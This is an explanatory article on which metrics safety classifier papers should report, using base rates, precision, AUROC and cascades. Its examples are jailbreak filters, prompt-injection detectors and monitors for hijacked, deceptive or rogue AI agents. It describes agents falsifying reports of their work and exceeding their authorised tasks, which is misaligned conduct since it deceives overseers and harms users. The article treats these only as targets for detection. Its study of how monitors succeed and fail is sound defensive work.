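# Which metrics safety classifier papers should report to support claims about deployment

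## What safety classifiers do and how their errors are counted

A safety classifier scores a prompt, a response, a post or a record of an AI agent's actions for harm, and flags it when the score passes a threshold. AI companies use these classifiers with their chatbots and agents to limit misuse. News sites and online platforms were already using them on readers' comments in the late 2010s. Every classifier misses some harmful items and flags some harmless ones. Papers that propose a classifier have to measure these errors, and the choice of metrics determines what a reader can conclude about how the classifier would perform in deployment.

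### Three kinds of classifier

A jailbreak is a prompt built to make a model produce what its safeguards should block. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but some jailbreaks get past this training, so some developers add a filter around the model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them on synthetic examples that follow a "constitution", a written set of rules about which content is allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for Claude Sonnet 4.5 built to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It scores the user's prompt and the model's answer together as the model writes, so a flag can stop the answer partway.

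A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in content that a model reads, meant to redirect the model. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes injections, which subvert the task an application has given the model, from jailbreaks, which attack the model's safety training. The injected request may be harmless in itself. In the paper's example, an email assistant reads an attacker's message and then sends spam without its user's approval. Because the user is the victim here, injection detectors screen incoming documents, web pages and tool outputs.

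*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) illustrates both kinds of error an injection detector can make, using tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking work for AI agents. In one task, the user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns the message "Password updated.", and PIGuard, a publicly released detector, gives this message the maximum score of 1.00. A deployment that drops flagged outputs then fails the task, even though it contains no attack. In another task, an attacker has written the description of a calendar event. If the detector lets that text through, the agent may act on it.

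Toxicity filters are the oldest of the three. The best known is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It will stay in service until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and publishers such as the *New York Times* built it into their comment systems. Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if its rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness would probably drive other people out of the conversation. The service takes a short text and returns a number between 0 and 1.

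### From a score to four outcomes

All three kinds of classifier flag an item x when its score s(x) is above a threshold τ. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for the classifiers that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A score above τ triggers a countermeasure, and otherwise the model continues answering.

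A classifier's score ranks items, and the threshold determines which ones are flagged. A score of 0.8 does not usually mean an 80% chance of harm, although some software presents it that way. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a data set that was half toxic and half not, a mix unlike that of any real comment section.

Somebody therefore has to choose the threshold. Liu tests fifteen injection detectors at a default of 0.5 and at a stricter setting. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic, for its first jailbreak filter, searched combinations of thresholds for the one that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms on several sets of ordinary prompts under fixed limits. Lowering a threshold can only add flags, so the classifier catches more harm but also raises more false alarms. An operating point is one chosen threshold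 together with the two error rates it gives.

At any operating point, each item falls into one of four groups. If a test set has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, and a classifier flags 900 of the harmful prompts and 10 of the harmless ones, the result is 900 true positives, 100 false negatives, 10 false positives and 990 true negatives.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
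| Harmful | 900 true positives (TP) | 100 false negatives (FN) | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 10 false positives (FP) | 990 true negatives (TN) | 1,000 |

The common metrics are all ratios of these four counts.

| Metric | Meaning | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (TPR, recall) | Share of harmful items that the classifier flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 900 / 1,000 = 90% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | Share of harmless items that the classifier flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 10 / 1,000 = 1% |
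| Precision | Share of flagged items that are harmful | TP / (TP + FP) | 900 / 910 = 98.9% |
| Accuracy | Share of all items that the classifier gets right | (TP + TN) / all items | 1,890 / 2,000 = 94.5% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and TPR | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 1,800 / 1,910 = 0.94 |

Some papers give the false-negative rate in place of the TPR. It is 1 − TPR, here 10%.

The TPR and the FPR each use a single row of the first table, so they stay the same if the test set contains more harmless prompts of the same sort. Precision, accuracy and F1 use both rows, so they depend on the proportion of harmful prompts. The precision of 98.9% is for a test set in which half the prompts are harmful. In real traffic, where harmful prompts are far rarer, the same classifier's precision can be much lower.

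Accuracy and F1 also combine the two types of error into one figure, which can hide a large difference between classifiers. Suppose a second classifier flags 990 of the harmful prompts and 100 of the harmless ones. It gets 1,890 prompts right, so its accuracy is again 94.5%, and its F1 is slightly higher, at 0.947 against 0.942. It also raises ten times as many false alarms. Someone choosing by F1 would pick the second classifier, but whether that is the right choice depends on how much harm a false alarm does, which F1 does not measure.

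A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows every operating point at once. It plots the TPR on the vertical axis against the FPR on the horizontal axis as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. The area under the curve, AUROC, is the integral of the TPR over the FPR from 0 to 1. It equals the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

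AUROC = P(s(harmful) > s(harmless)) + ½ P(s(harmful) = s(harmless))

Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. With the threshold at 0.75, the classifier catches two of the three harmful prompts and raises no false alarms. At 0.3, it catches all three and flags one harmless prompt. The AUROC is the same in both cases because it depends on how the scores rank the prompts, not on the threshold. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The 2,000-prompt example gives only one point on the ROC curve, at an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 90%, which does not determine the AUROC. Nor does an AUROC alone determine the TPR at the threshold a deployment would use.

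All of these figures depend on what counts as one item. Liu ran PIGuard at its default threshold on harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo, and it flagged 29.5% of them. But an agent reads several outputs per task, and 59.8% of the tasks contained at least one of these false alarms. The per-task rate better reflects the effect on users, because they lose the whole task to a single flag.

### What a flag triggers

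The simplest response to flagged content is to block it. Jacob and colleagues describe a system in which the detector forwards harmless queries to the model unchanged and flagged queries get a refusal. For agents, Liu assumes that the system either drops the flagged output or stops the task and asks a human, and Liu counts the task as lost in both cases.

A flag can also send the request to a weaker model. When the biology classifier for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flags a request, the less capable Opus 5 answers instead. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company accepted the many false positives because it wanted to release the model for other uses while it refined the classifier, and because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *Anthropic’s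 Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. That figure covers only flags, so it doesn't show how much the TPR changed.

The response to a flagged request can differ by type of request within one product. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that on the Fable models, including Fable 5.2, flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, flagged requests about offensive hacking techniques go to Opus 4.8, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no answer from any model. The same checks cover files, search results and other material that the model reads, so text that someone else wrote can trigger a block. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, written for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex,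 also describes a fallback, warning that the system may mistake legitimate security work for misuse and reroute it to the older GPT-5.2.

In comment moderation, flagged comments usually go to a human reviewer. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* describes how Talk, a commenting system for publishers, uses Perspective with a default threshold of 0.8. Talk first warns the commenter, who can rewrite the comment. If the new version still scores above the threshold, it stays off the page until a moderator reviews it. A false alarm delays the commenter and takes up some of a moderator's time, and the moderators' working hours limit how many flags the system can usefully produce.

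Finally, a flag may only trigger a second classifier that uses more compute. Anthropic's newer jailbreak filter begins with a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it guards and adds almost no compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and that the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds to decide which prompts get a second check. Their system allows prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a large language model. In their tests, the large model had to judge about 8% of prompts, and the combination had a lower error rate than either part alone, though with wide error bars. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) argues more generally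 that a useful safeguard should recognise when its confidence is too low for automatic blocking and pass those cases to a model that uses more compute or to a person. The extra step may make users wait. OpenAI tells users of some models that a request "requires additional safety checks, which can take extra time".

Readers therefore need to know what a flag does to interpret an error rate. A filter that refused 5.5% of all queries would block queries that are presumably nearly all harmless. The same rate is a small problem for a first stage that only passes flagged items on for further checking.

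### Research claims and deployment claims

A paper about a safety classifier may make a research claim, which is that the classifier's scores carry information that separates harmful items from harmless ones. An AUROC well above 0.5 on sound test data is strong evidence for this. A paper may also make a deployment claim, which is that an operator can put the classifier into use. That claim needs evidence about the particular threshold, the particular stream of traffic and the consequence of each flag.

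*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, shows that a classifier with a high AUROC can still miss most positives at a low FPR. The paper trained linear probes to detect agents that report false results and tested them on records of complete tasks, 37 with falsified reports and 295 without. The AUROC was 0.979. From this, *AgentDecept* concludes that the activations contain "a detectable signal" and that probes can serve as an additional source of evidence in audits, which is a fair research claim. With the threshold set for a 1% FPR, however, the probe caught only 7 of the 37 falsified records (18.9%). It caught 21 at a 2% FPR and all 37 at 5%.

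The paper set the 1% false alarm rate per turn, meaning per step in the agent's work, but counted detections per complete record. If false alarms occurred independently on each turn, an honest record of 20 turns would have an 18% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰). An operator who stopped a task at the first flag would interrupt a good deal of honest work and still miss most of the deception.

Akinrele and Gowda make the same distinction between testing whether a detector scores attacks higher than ordinary prompts (ranking) and testing whether its allow-or-block decisions are good enough under a limit on false alarms (deployment). F1 depends on a threshold, but a high F1 does not show that a detector meets the deployment standard. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested three injection detectors that all had F1 scores above 0.96 on data resembling their training set, and found that they flagged a substantial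 share of harmless prompts about security.

Evidence for deployment claims can come from real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues measured the flag rate of 0.05% on requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. They used a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores live requests without acting on them. For the first version of the filter, *Constitutional Classifiers* had reported a rise in refusals of 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals. A flag rate counts every flagged query, including any that really were harmful, so it is not quite an FPR. When almost all traffic is harmless, it is still an approximate ceiling on the FPR. It can't be used to calculate the TPR, because nobody knows how many harmful queries went unflagged.

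## From the base rate to a tolerable false-positive rate

Suppose a company runs the classifier from the 2,000-prompt example, with its TPR of 90% and FPR of 1%, on 1,000,000 prompts a day, of which 100 are harmful. The base rate, the share of items in real traffic that are harmful, is then 0.01%. The classifier catches 90 of the 100 harmful prompts, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999. Only 0.9% of its 10,089 flags are correct, compared with 98.9% on the test set.

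### Precision as a function of the base rate

The same calculation works for any base rate π. A share π × TPR of all items is harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − π) × FPR is harmless and flagged. Precision is the harmful part of the total:

precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The formula assumes that only the proportions change between the test set and real traffic. If harmless prompts in service tend to score higher than those in the test set, the true FPR is higher and the precision lower. With the TPR held at 90%, a day of traffic in the example gives these results:

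| FPR | Correct flags a day | False flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

A real classifier would lose some TPR as its operator raised the threshold, so the lower rows are optimistic. The TPR has little effect on precision here. If the classifier caught all 100 harmful prompts at an FPR of 1%, its precision would rise from 0.9% to 1.0%.

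Solving the formula for the FPR gives the highest rate that a wanted precision P allows:

FPR = TPR × π / (1 − π) × (1 − P) / P

If half of all flags must be correct, the last factor is 1, and the FPR can be at most 0.009%, slightly below the base rate. A precision of 90% requires an FPR of 0.001%, and a precision of 10% allows about 0.08%. An operator can also start from the number of flags reviewers can read. If they can read 500 a day and 90 of those are correct, 410 can be false, which allows an FPR of 0.04% and gives a precision of 18%.

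Intrusion detection systems, which search a network's logs for signs of attack, had this problem long before chatbots. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), imagined a small site that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions. Each intrusion leaves traces in about ten records, so 0.002% of the records belong to an intrusion. A detector that catches every intrusion with an FPR of 0.001% then has a precision of 66%. With a TPR of 70%, which Axelsson thought more realistic, precision is still 58%. A higher FPR lowers precision much more. If each block of ten records counts as one event, the day has 100,000 events, so an FPR of 0.1% means 100 false alarms against at most two correct ones, and precision falls to about 2%.

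Axelsson concluded that the FPR is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector, and that designers should compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect to catch. Several detectors with published results at the time had FPRs ten to a thousand times too high for this imagined site, though the best came close. Axelsson knew of no experiments on how security staff react to false alarms, and relied instead on studies of operators in settings such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false.

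Axelsson also calculated the probability that there is no intrusion when there is no alarm. It is close to 100% for almost any detector, because intrusions are so rare. The same holds for safety classifiers. In the example traffic, a classifier that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 99.99%, and 99.99% of its unflagged prompts would be harmless, so neither figure is evidence that a classifier works.

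### Test sets full of attacks

Many recent evaluations still use test sets in which attacks are common. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of systems that detect compromised or abnormal agents from records of their actions. In the test sets that contained both normal and anomalous samples, attacks or other anomalies made up 16.5% to 86.3% of the samples. None of the evaluations varied that share, and only four reported a metric that did not depend on a single threshold.

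The three researchers then trained their own detectors on AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic agent sessions, some of them hijacked by prompt injection. One detector, a logistic regression that used the names of the tools the agent had called and features such as session length, had an AUROC of 0.879. They set its threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. On 831 hijacked and 825 harmless test sessions, its TPR was 77.1% and its FPR 19.2%. These rates give a precision of about 80% on the test set. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, precision would be 7.6%, with about twelve false alerts for every correct one. At 0.1%, it would be 0.4%.

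A neural network that read the sequence of tool calls ranked sessions better, but this helped only partly. It had an AUROC of 0.936 and an FPR of 4.5%, and its precision at a 2% attack rate was 23.8%. AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request, had a precision of 7.3% on the same sessions when run with its own decision rule and an open-weight model.

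Precision also depended on the choice of harmless sessions. AgentDrift contains ordinary sessions and hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that look harmful. The logistic regression flagged 11.8% of the ordinary sessions and 38.7% of the hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was therefore 11.7% if all harmless sessions were ordinary, 3.9% if all were hard negatives, and 7.6% with the benchmark's own mix, in which 27% of harmless sessions were hard negatives. Two papers could report precisions that differ by a factor of three for the same detector and base rate because they tested on different harmless sessions.

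One detector kept precision above 50% at a 2% attack rate. It read the full text of each session and flagged none of the 825 harmless ones. Abbasi and colleagues attribute this result to wording that AgentDrift's generator left in each kind of session. On another benchmark, the detector ranked sessions about as well as chance.

A paper can adjust precision for the base rate and still assume a base rate that is too high. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors for coding agents that go rogue, meaning they exceed their authorised task in a way that causes or risks harm. The best of its four main monitors asked a language model to judge each step. On 108 rogue and 108 clean records, it had a TPR of 95.4% and an FPR of 5.6%, or six false alarms. The paper then used these rates to calculate precision at a base rate of 8.1%, the share of rogue records in its larger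 test set, and reported 0.60 "at realistic base rates".

Felicia and colleagues defend 8.1% as conservative, because other benchmarks and an industry report give failure rates between 24% and 82%. But benchmarks such as AgentHarm, the source of the highest of these figures, use tasks chosen to bring out harmful behaviour, so their failure rates say little about ordinary work. The paper also explains that it had to generate its records artificially because real rogue events are too rare for statistical evaluation. With a base rate of 0.1%, the same monitor has a precision of about 1.7%:

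0.954 × 0.001 / (0.954 × 0.001 + 0.056 × 0.999) = 0.017

To keep a precision of 0.60 at that base rate, the monitor would need an FPR of 0.06%. Its FPR in the test was almost ninety times higher. But the language model is more precise than a set of 847 pattern-matching rules at every base rate, because the rules had a higher FPR (77.8%) and a lower TPR.

### Messages, sessions and cascades

False alarms add up over the messages of a conversation, as they do over the steps of an agent's task in *AgentDecept*. If a classifier has an FPR of 0.1% per message and its false alarms are independent, 2.0% of harmless 20-message sessions contain at least one (1 − 0.999²⁰). A user who sends 600 harmless messages in a month has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm, so a company that suspended accounts at the first flag would suspend almost half of such users. Real false alarms are not independent,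 because someone who writes about toxicology or network security may trigger several in one conversation. The share of 20-message sessions with a false alarm is therefore between 0.1% and 2%, and finding where it falls in that range requires counting flagged sessions.

Counting by session can also move the base rate in either direction. In the example, the 1,000,000 daily prompts make up 50,000 sessions of 20 messages each. If the 100 harmful prompts come from 100 different sessions, 0.2% of sessions are harmful, and the precision per session is about 8%, about the same as per message. If five persistent users send 20 harmful prompts each, only 0.01% of sessions are harmful. The classifier would probably flag all five, along with about 990 harmless sessions, for a precision of 0.5%. Axelsson called this the unit of analysis problem, fixed the unit at ten log records, and left the problem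 for later work.

Two-stage filters, or cascades, can bring the FPR down because their rates multiply. If the second classifier only sees what the first has flagged, and an item needs both flags, then

overall FPR = FPR of stage 1 × FPR of stage 2 on the harmless items it receives

and the TPRs multiply in the same way. Take a first stage with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, and a second stage with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1% on the items it receives. Together they have a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.05%. In the example traffic, the first stage alone would raise about 50,000 false flags a day, and the cascade raises 500. The first stage also makes the second one's task easier, since the share of harmful items rises from 0.01% in all traffic to 0.19% in the part that reaches the second stage.

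The second stage's FPR has to be measured on the harmless prompts that the first stage flags, though. These prompts look more harmful than average, so the second stage may well flag them too. If it flags 10% of them instead of 1%, the cascade raises 5,000 false flags a day, and precision drops from 15% to 1.8%. Multiplying two FPRs measured separately on ordinary prompts can therefore make a cascade look much better than it is.

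In production, the first stage of Anthropic's newer jailbreak filter sent 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage flagged about 1 in 110 of the exchanges it received. In an earlier version without the probe, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks from their own tests, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. The low threshold matters because the system can't catch an attack that the first stage doesn't flag. They set the second threshold so that the second classifier alone flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

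The stages' FPRs no longer simply multiply if the first stage can flag items on its own. Felicia and colleagues tested a hybrid in which pattern-matching rules decided the cases that looked clear in either direction and sent only the uncertain ones to a language model. The hybrid had an FPR of 44.4%, compared with 5.6% for the language model alone, and its TPR was also lower. Kramár and colleagues use the same general design for Gemini, but with a much better first stage, a probe. The overall FPR is the share of harmless prompts that the probe flags outright, plus the share it passes on multiplied by the language model's FPR on those. If two classifiers run side by side and either can trigger a block, as with separate filters for prompts and answers, the overall FPR is the sum of their FPRs minus any overlap.

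### Why average precision does not transfer between test sets

Precision at one threshold depends on the base rate, and so does any summary built from it. Average precision (AUPRC) covers all levels of recall. It goes through the thresholds from the strictest to the loosest, multiplies the precision at each one by the TPR gained since the last, and adds up the results:

AUPRC = Σₖ (TPRₖ − TPRₖ₋₁) × precisionₖ

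In the six-prompt example of the previous section, the harmful prompts scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and the harmless ones 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Precision is 1 at each of the first two harmful prompts and 3/4 at the third, so the AUPRC is (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.92. If only 1% of prompts were harmful, and harmful and harmless prompts each kept the same score distribution, precision at the third would fall to 0.03 and the AUPRC to 0.68. The AUROC would be 0.89 in both cases.

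A random scorer has an AUPRC equal to the base rate of its test set. An AUPRC of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance on a balanced test set but far above chance on one with 1% harmful items. In *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019) describe monitoring a fraud detector whose AUPRC was falling over time. The share of fraudulent transactions was also falling, so they could not tell whether the detector had become worse. In a simulation, they scored data with the best possible model while lowering the share of positives from 50% to 0.1%. AUPRC and F1 fell sharply, although the model and the two classes stayed the same.

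Their remedy is to choose a reference base rate π₀ and calculate the precision at every threshold as if the test set had that base rate. This is the formula at the start of this section, with π₀ in place of π. On credit card data with 0.17% fraud, the result closely matched the average from 1,000 random subsamples that had the reference rate. Abbasi and colleagues call the measure prevalence-weighted average precision, and they report it for several attack rates:

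| Detector | AUROC | Weighted average precision at 10% attacks | At 2% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.879 | 0.523 | 0.232 | 0.156 |
| Neural network on tool-call sequence | 0.936 | 0.699 | 0.382 | 0.265 |
| Random scorer | 0.500 | 0.102 | 0.022 | 0.011 |

Weighting also makes better use of small test sets than discarding attacks to reach the target rate. An earlier version of the study discarded attacks, and its confidence interval for the logistic regression at a 2% attack rate was about two and a half times as wide as with weighting.

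The same correction works for F1. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling language models, gives it in this form:

F1 at π₀ = 2 TPR / (2 TPR + ((1 − π₀) / π₀) × FPR + FNR)

where FNR is the false-negative rate. The F1 of 0.94 in the 2,000-prompt example falls to 0.018 at a base rate of 0.01%.

Siblini and colleagues advise setting π₀ close to the base rate of the intended use. On four data sets with fewer than 1% positives, setting π₀ to 50% made the corrected metrics rank models more like AUROC than like the original precision metrics. The correction also doesn't adjust for differences between the harmless items, so if one paper tests on small talk and another on harmless questions about explosives, their results are not comparable even with the same π₀.

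### Choosing between AUPRC and AUROC

Researchers disagree about whether AUPRC is the better summary when positives are rare. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) argues that ROC plots mislead readers in such cases. At one operating point, its simulated classifier had a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 16%. Precision at that point was about 75% with equal numbers of positives and negatives, and about 25% with ten times as many negatives as positives, but the ROC curve looked the same in both cases.

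They also retested published tools that search genomes for microRNA genes. Their harder test set had 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates. On that set, RNAmicro had the best AUROC, at 0.886, but an AUPRC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC (0.772) but a higher AUPRC (0.106), so which tool ranked higher depended on the metric.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general rule that AUPRC is better for rare positives. They express both metrics as averages over thresholds t, each set at the score of a randomly drawn positive:

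AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / share of all items that score above t]

The main difference is the division in the second formula. At a strict threshold few items score above t, so a false positive there lowers AUPRC sharply. Suppose a harmless item scores just above a harmful one, and a better model swaps them. AUROC rises by the same amount wherever the pair is in the ranking, but AUPRC rises most if the pair is near the top. The choice between the metrics should therefore depend on which mistakes matter. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false positives are serious and fairness between groups is not a concern. They recommend AUROC when misses are serious or nobody knows yet how the model will be used. They found 424 papers that stated the general rule, 167 of them without any citation.

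The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Saito and Rehmsmeier mainly address what a reader can learn from a plot, and McDermott and colleagues accept that precision-recall curves are useful to people who deploy a model. They object to treating the rarity of positives as sufficient reason to choose models by the area under the curve. When a filter is allowed to flag only a tiny share of traffic, mistakes among the highest scores matter most, which favors AUPRC. But AUPRC also averages over thresholds the operator would never use, so a paper that makes a deployment claim still needs to report precision and TPR at the chosen threshold.

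Another drawback of AUPRC is that selecting models by it can favor groups with more positives. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, with 5% and 1% positives, and repeatedly picked the model with the best overall AUPRC. Ranking improved in the 5% group but, in one version of the experiment, worsened in the 1% group. Selecting by AUROC improved ranking in both groups.

### Working with an unknown base rate

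An obvious objection is that the base rate is often unknown. Axelsson guessed at two intrusions a day and asked for measurements to replace the guess. Abbasi and colleagues describe the share of successfully hijacked sessions as probably "small and unknown". Published estimates of how much real AI traffic is harmful are hard to find, and Anthropic's production figures are flag rates, which measure how much traffic was flagged rather than how much was harmful.

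A flag rate gives an upper bound on the base rate. Correct flags are a subset of all flags, so π × TPR cannot exceed the flag rate, and π cannot exceed the flag rate divided by the TPR. Anthropic's newer filter flagged 0.05% of queries. If it catches at least half of the harmful queries in real traffic, at most 0.1% of queries are harmful in the way it is meant to detect. The weak point is the TPR, which comes from tests and may be lower for real attackers, and a lower TPR would raise the bound. The bound also applies only to harm involving weapons of mass destruction and to the users of one model.

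Labelling a random sample of traffic would give a direct estimate, but a costly one. At a base rate of 0.01%, a sample of 10,000 prompts contains one harmful prompt on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none. Precision is easier to measure once a classifier is in service, because the operator only has to label a sample of the flagged items. Someone reading a paper before deployment doesn't have that option, so the paper should report precision for a range of base rates. For a TPR of 90%, the range looks like this:

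| Base rate | Precision at FPR 1% | At FPR 0.1% | At FPR 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |
| 0.001% | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8% |

Dividing the base rate by ten has almost the same effect as multiplying the FPR by ten, so even a guess at the base rate that is within a factor of ten narrows the tolerable FPR considerably. A range of base rates also reflects change over time better than a single value does. Siblini and colleagues note that in some applications the share of positives varies tenfold from one day to the next. Abbasi and colleagues used attack rates from 1% to 10%, and the size of their test pools set the lower end. That range may still be too high for a general chatbot.

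A reader can also calculate the base rate at which half of the flags would be correct, FPR / (TPR + FPR). This rate is 1.1% for the classifier with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, 5.5% for the language-model monitor of Felicia and colleagues, and 20% for the logistic regression of Abbasi and colleagues. It is much easier to judge whether the base rate of harm in a particular service is likely to be above or below such a figure than to estimate that base rate exactly.

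### When a high false-positive rate is worth its cost

Another objection is that a low FPR is not always the right aim. Precision treats a flag as good or bad and ignores how bad a miss would be. If a miss costs C_miss and a false flag costs C_false, the expected cost per item is

expected cost = π × (1 − TPR) × C_miss + (1 − π) × FPR × C_false

The best threshold is the one with the lowest expected cost. Suppose the classifier in the example has four possible operating points, and let a false flag cost 1 unit. The table gives the cost of a day's traffic, with 100 harmful prompts in 1,000,000, for two different costs of a miss:

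| FPR | TPR | Misses a day | False flags a day | Daily cost if a miss costs 10,000 | Daily cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 70% | 30 | 1,000 | 301,000 | 4,000 |
| 1% | 90% | 10 | 9,999 | 110,000 | 11,000 |
| 5% | 97% | 3 | 49,995 | 80,000 | 50,300 |
| 20% | 99% | 1 | 199,980 | 210,000 | 200,100 |
| No classifier | 0% | 100 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

If a miss costs 10,000 times as much as a false flag, the best of these points has an FPR of 5%, although only 0.2% of its flags are correct. If a miss costs 100 times as much, the best FPR is 0.1%, and at an FPR of 1% the company would do slightly better without the classifier. More generally, lowering the threshold pays as long as

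gain in TPR / rise in FPR > ((1 − π) / π) × (C_false / C_miss)

With a base rate of 0.01% and a cost ratio of 10,000, the right-hand side is almost exactly 1. Raising the FPR from 1% to 5% is therefore worthwhile, because TPR rises by 7 points and FPR by only 4, but raising it further to 20% is not, because TPR rises by 2 points and FPR by 15.

This reasoning supports Anthropic's decision to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, if its estimate of the harm from misuse was right. The tolerable false-positive rate also depends on what happens to flagged prompts. Sending 50,000 harmless prompts a day to a weaker model is a nuisance for users, but having people review them would take 250 reviewers reading 200 each, and by Axelsson's argument the reviewers would soon stop paying attention. The TPR of the whole system, reviewers included, would then fall below the classifier's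 own. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in network security, where acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes rules that base the response on waiting times.

The costs of errors are hard to quantify, and companies seldom publish theirs. Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds for their Gemini probes by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, with the largest weight on false flags in harmless traffic unrelated to hacking. Google DeepMind could choose such weights even if it considers a missed cyberattack worse than a false flag, because the weights should also reflect the base rate. In the expected-cost formula, the weight on the FPR is (1 − π) × C_false and the weight on the false-negative rate is π × C_miss. At a base rate of 0.01%, the FPR deserves about twice the weight of the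 false-negative rate even if a miss is 5,000 times as costly as a false flag.

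## What the area under the ROC curve and effect sizes leave out

The sensible false-positive rates in the examples so far range from about 0.001%, for a filter whose flags should nearly all be correct, to 5%, for one that guards against a catastrophe. AUROC averages the TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 100%, weighting them equally. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, a paper on privacy attacks, that FPRs above 50% account for more than half of the area. A filter with such an FPR would block most harmless prompts, so its TPR there does not matter to an operator.

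FPRs up to 1% take up a hundredth of the horizontal axis and can add at most 0.01 to the AUROC. This puts a limit on what a high AUROC guarantees. To the left of a given FPR α, the area under the curve is at most α times the TPR at α, because the curve never falls. To the right it is at most 1 − α. For a classifier with an AUROC of A, it follows that

TPR at α ≥ (A − (1 − α)) / α

An AUROC of 0.995 guarantees a TPR of at least 50% at an FPR of 1%, but an AUROC of 0.99 doesn't guarantee a TPR above zero at that FPR. At an FPR of 0.1%, the AUROC must be above 0.999 for any such guarantee. These are worst cases, in which all the harmful prompts that the classifier misses score just below the threshold, and so above nearly all harmless ones. Estimating the typical TPR requires a model of how the scores are distributed.

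### What to expect when scores are normal

Suppose the harmless and harmful scores are both normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the harmless scores have mean 0 while the harmful scores have mean d. Then d is the effect size, or Cohen's d, which is the gap between the two means in standard deviations.

The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one is also normal, with mean d and variance 1 + 1 = 2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

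AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* (Austin and Steyerberg, 2012) derives the same formula for models that predict medical outcomes.

For an FPR of α, the threshold has to be at z, the point that a share α of the harmless scores exceeds. It is 2.33 for an FPR of 1% and 3.09 for 0.1%. A harmful score has mean d, so it exceeds z with probability

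TPR at FPR α = Φ(d − z)

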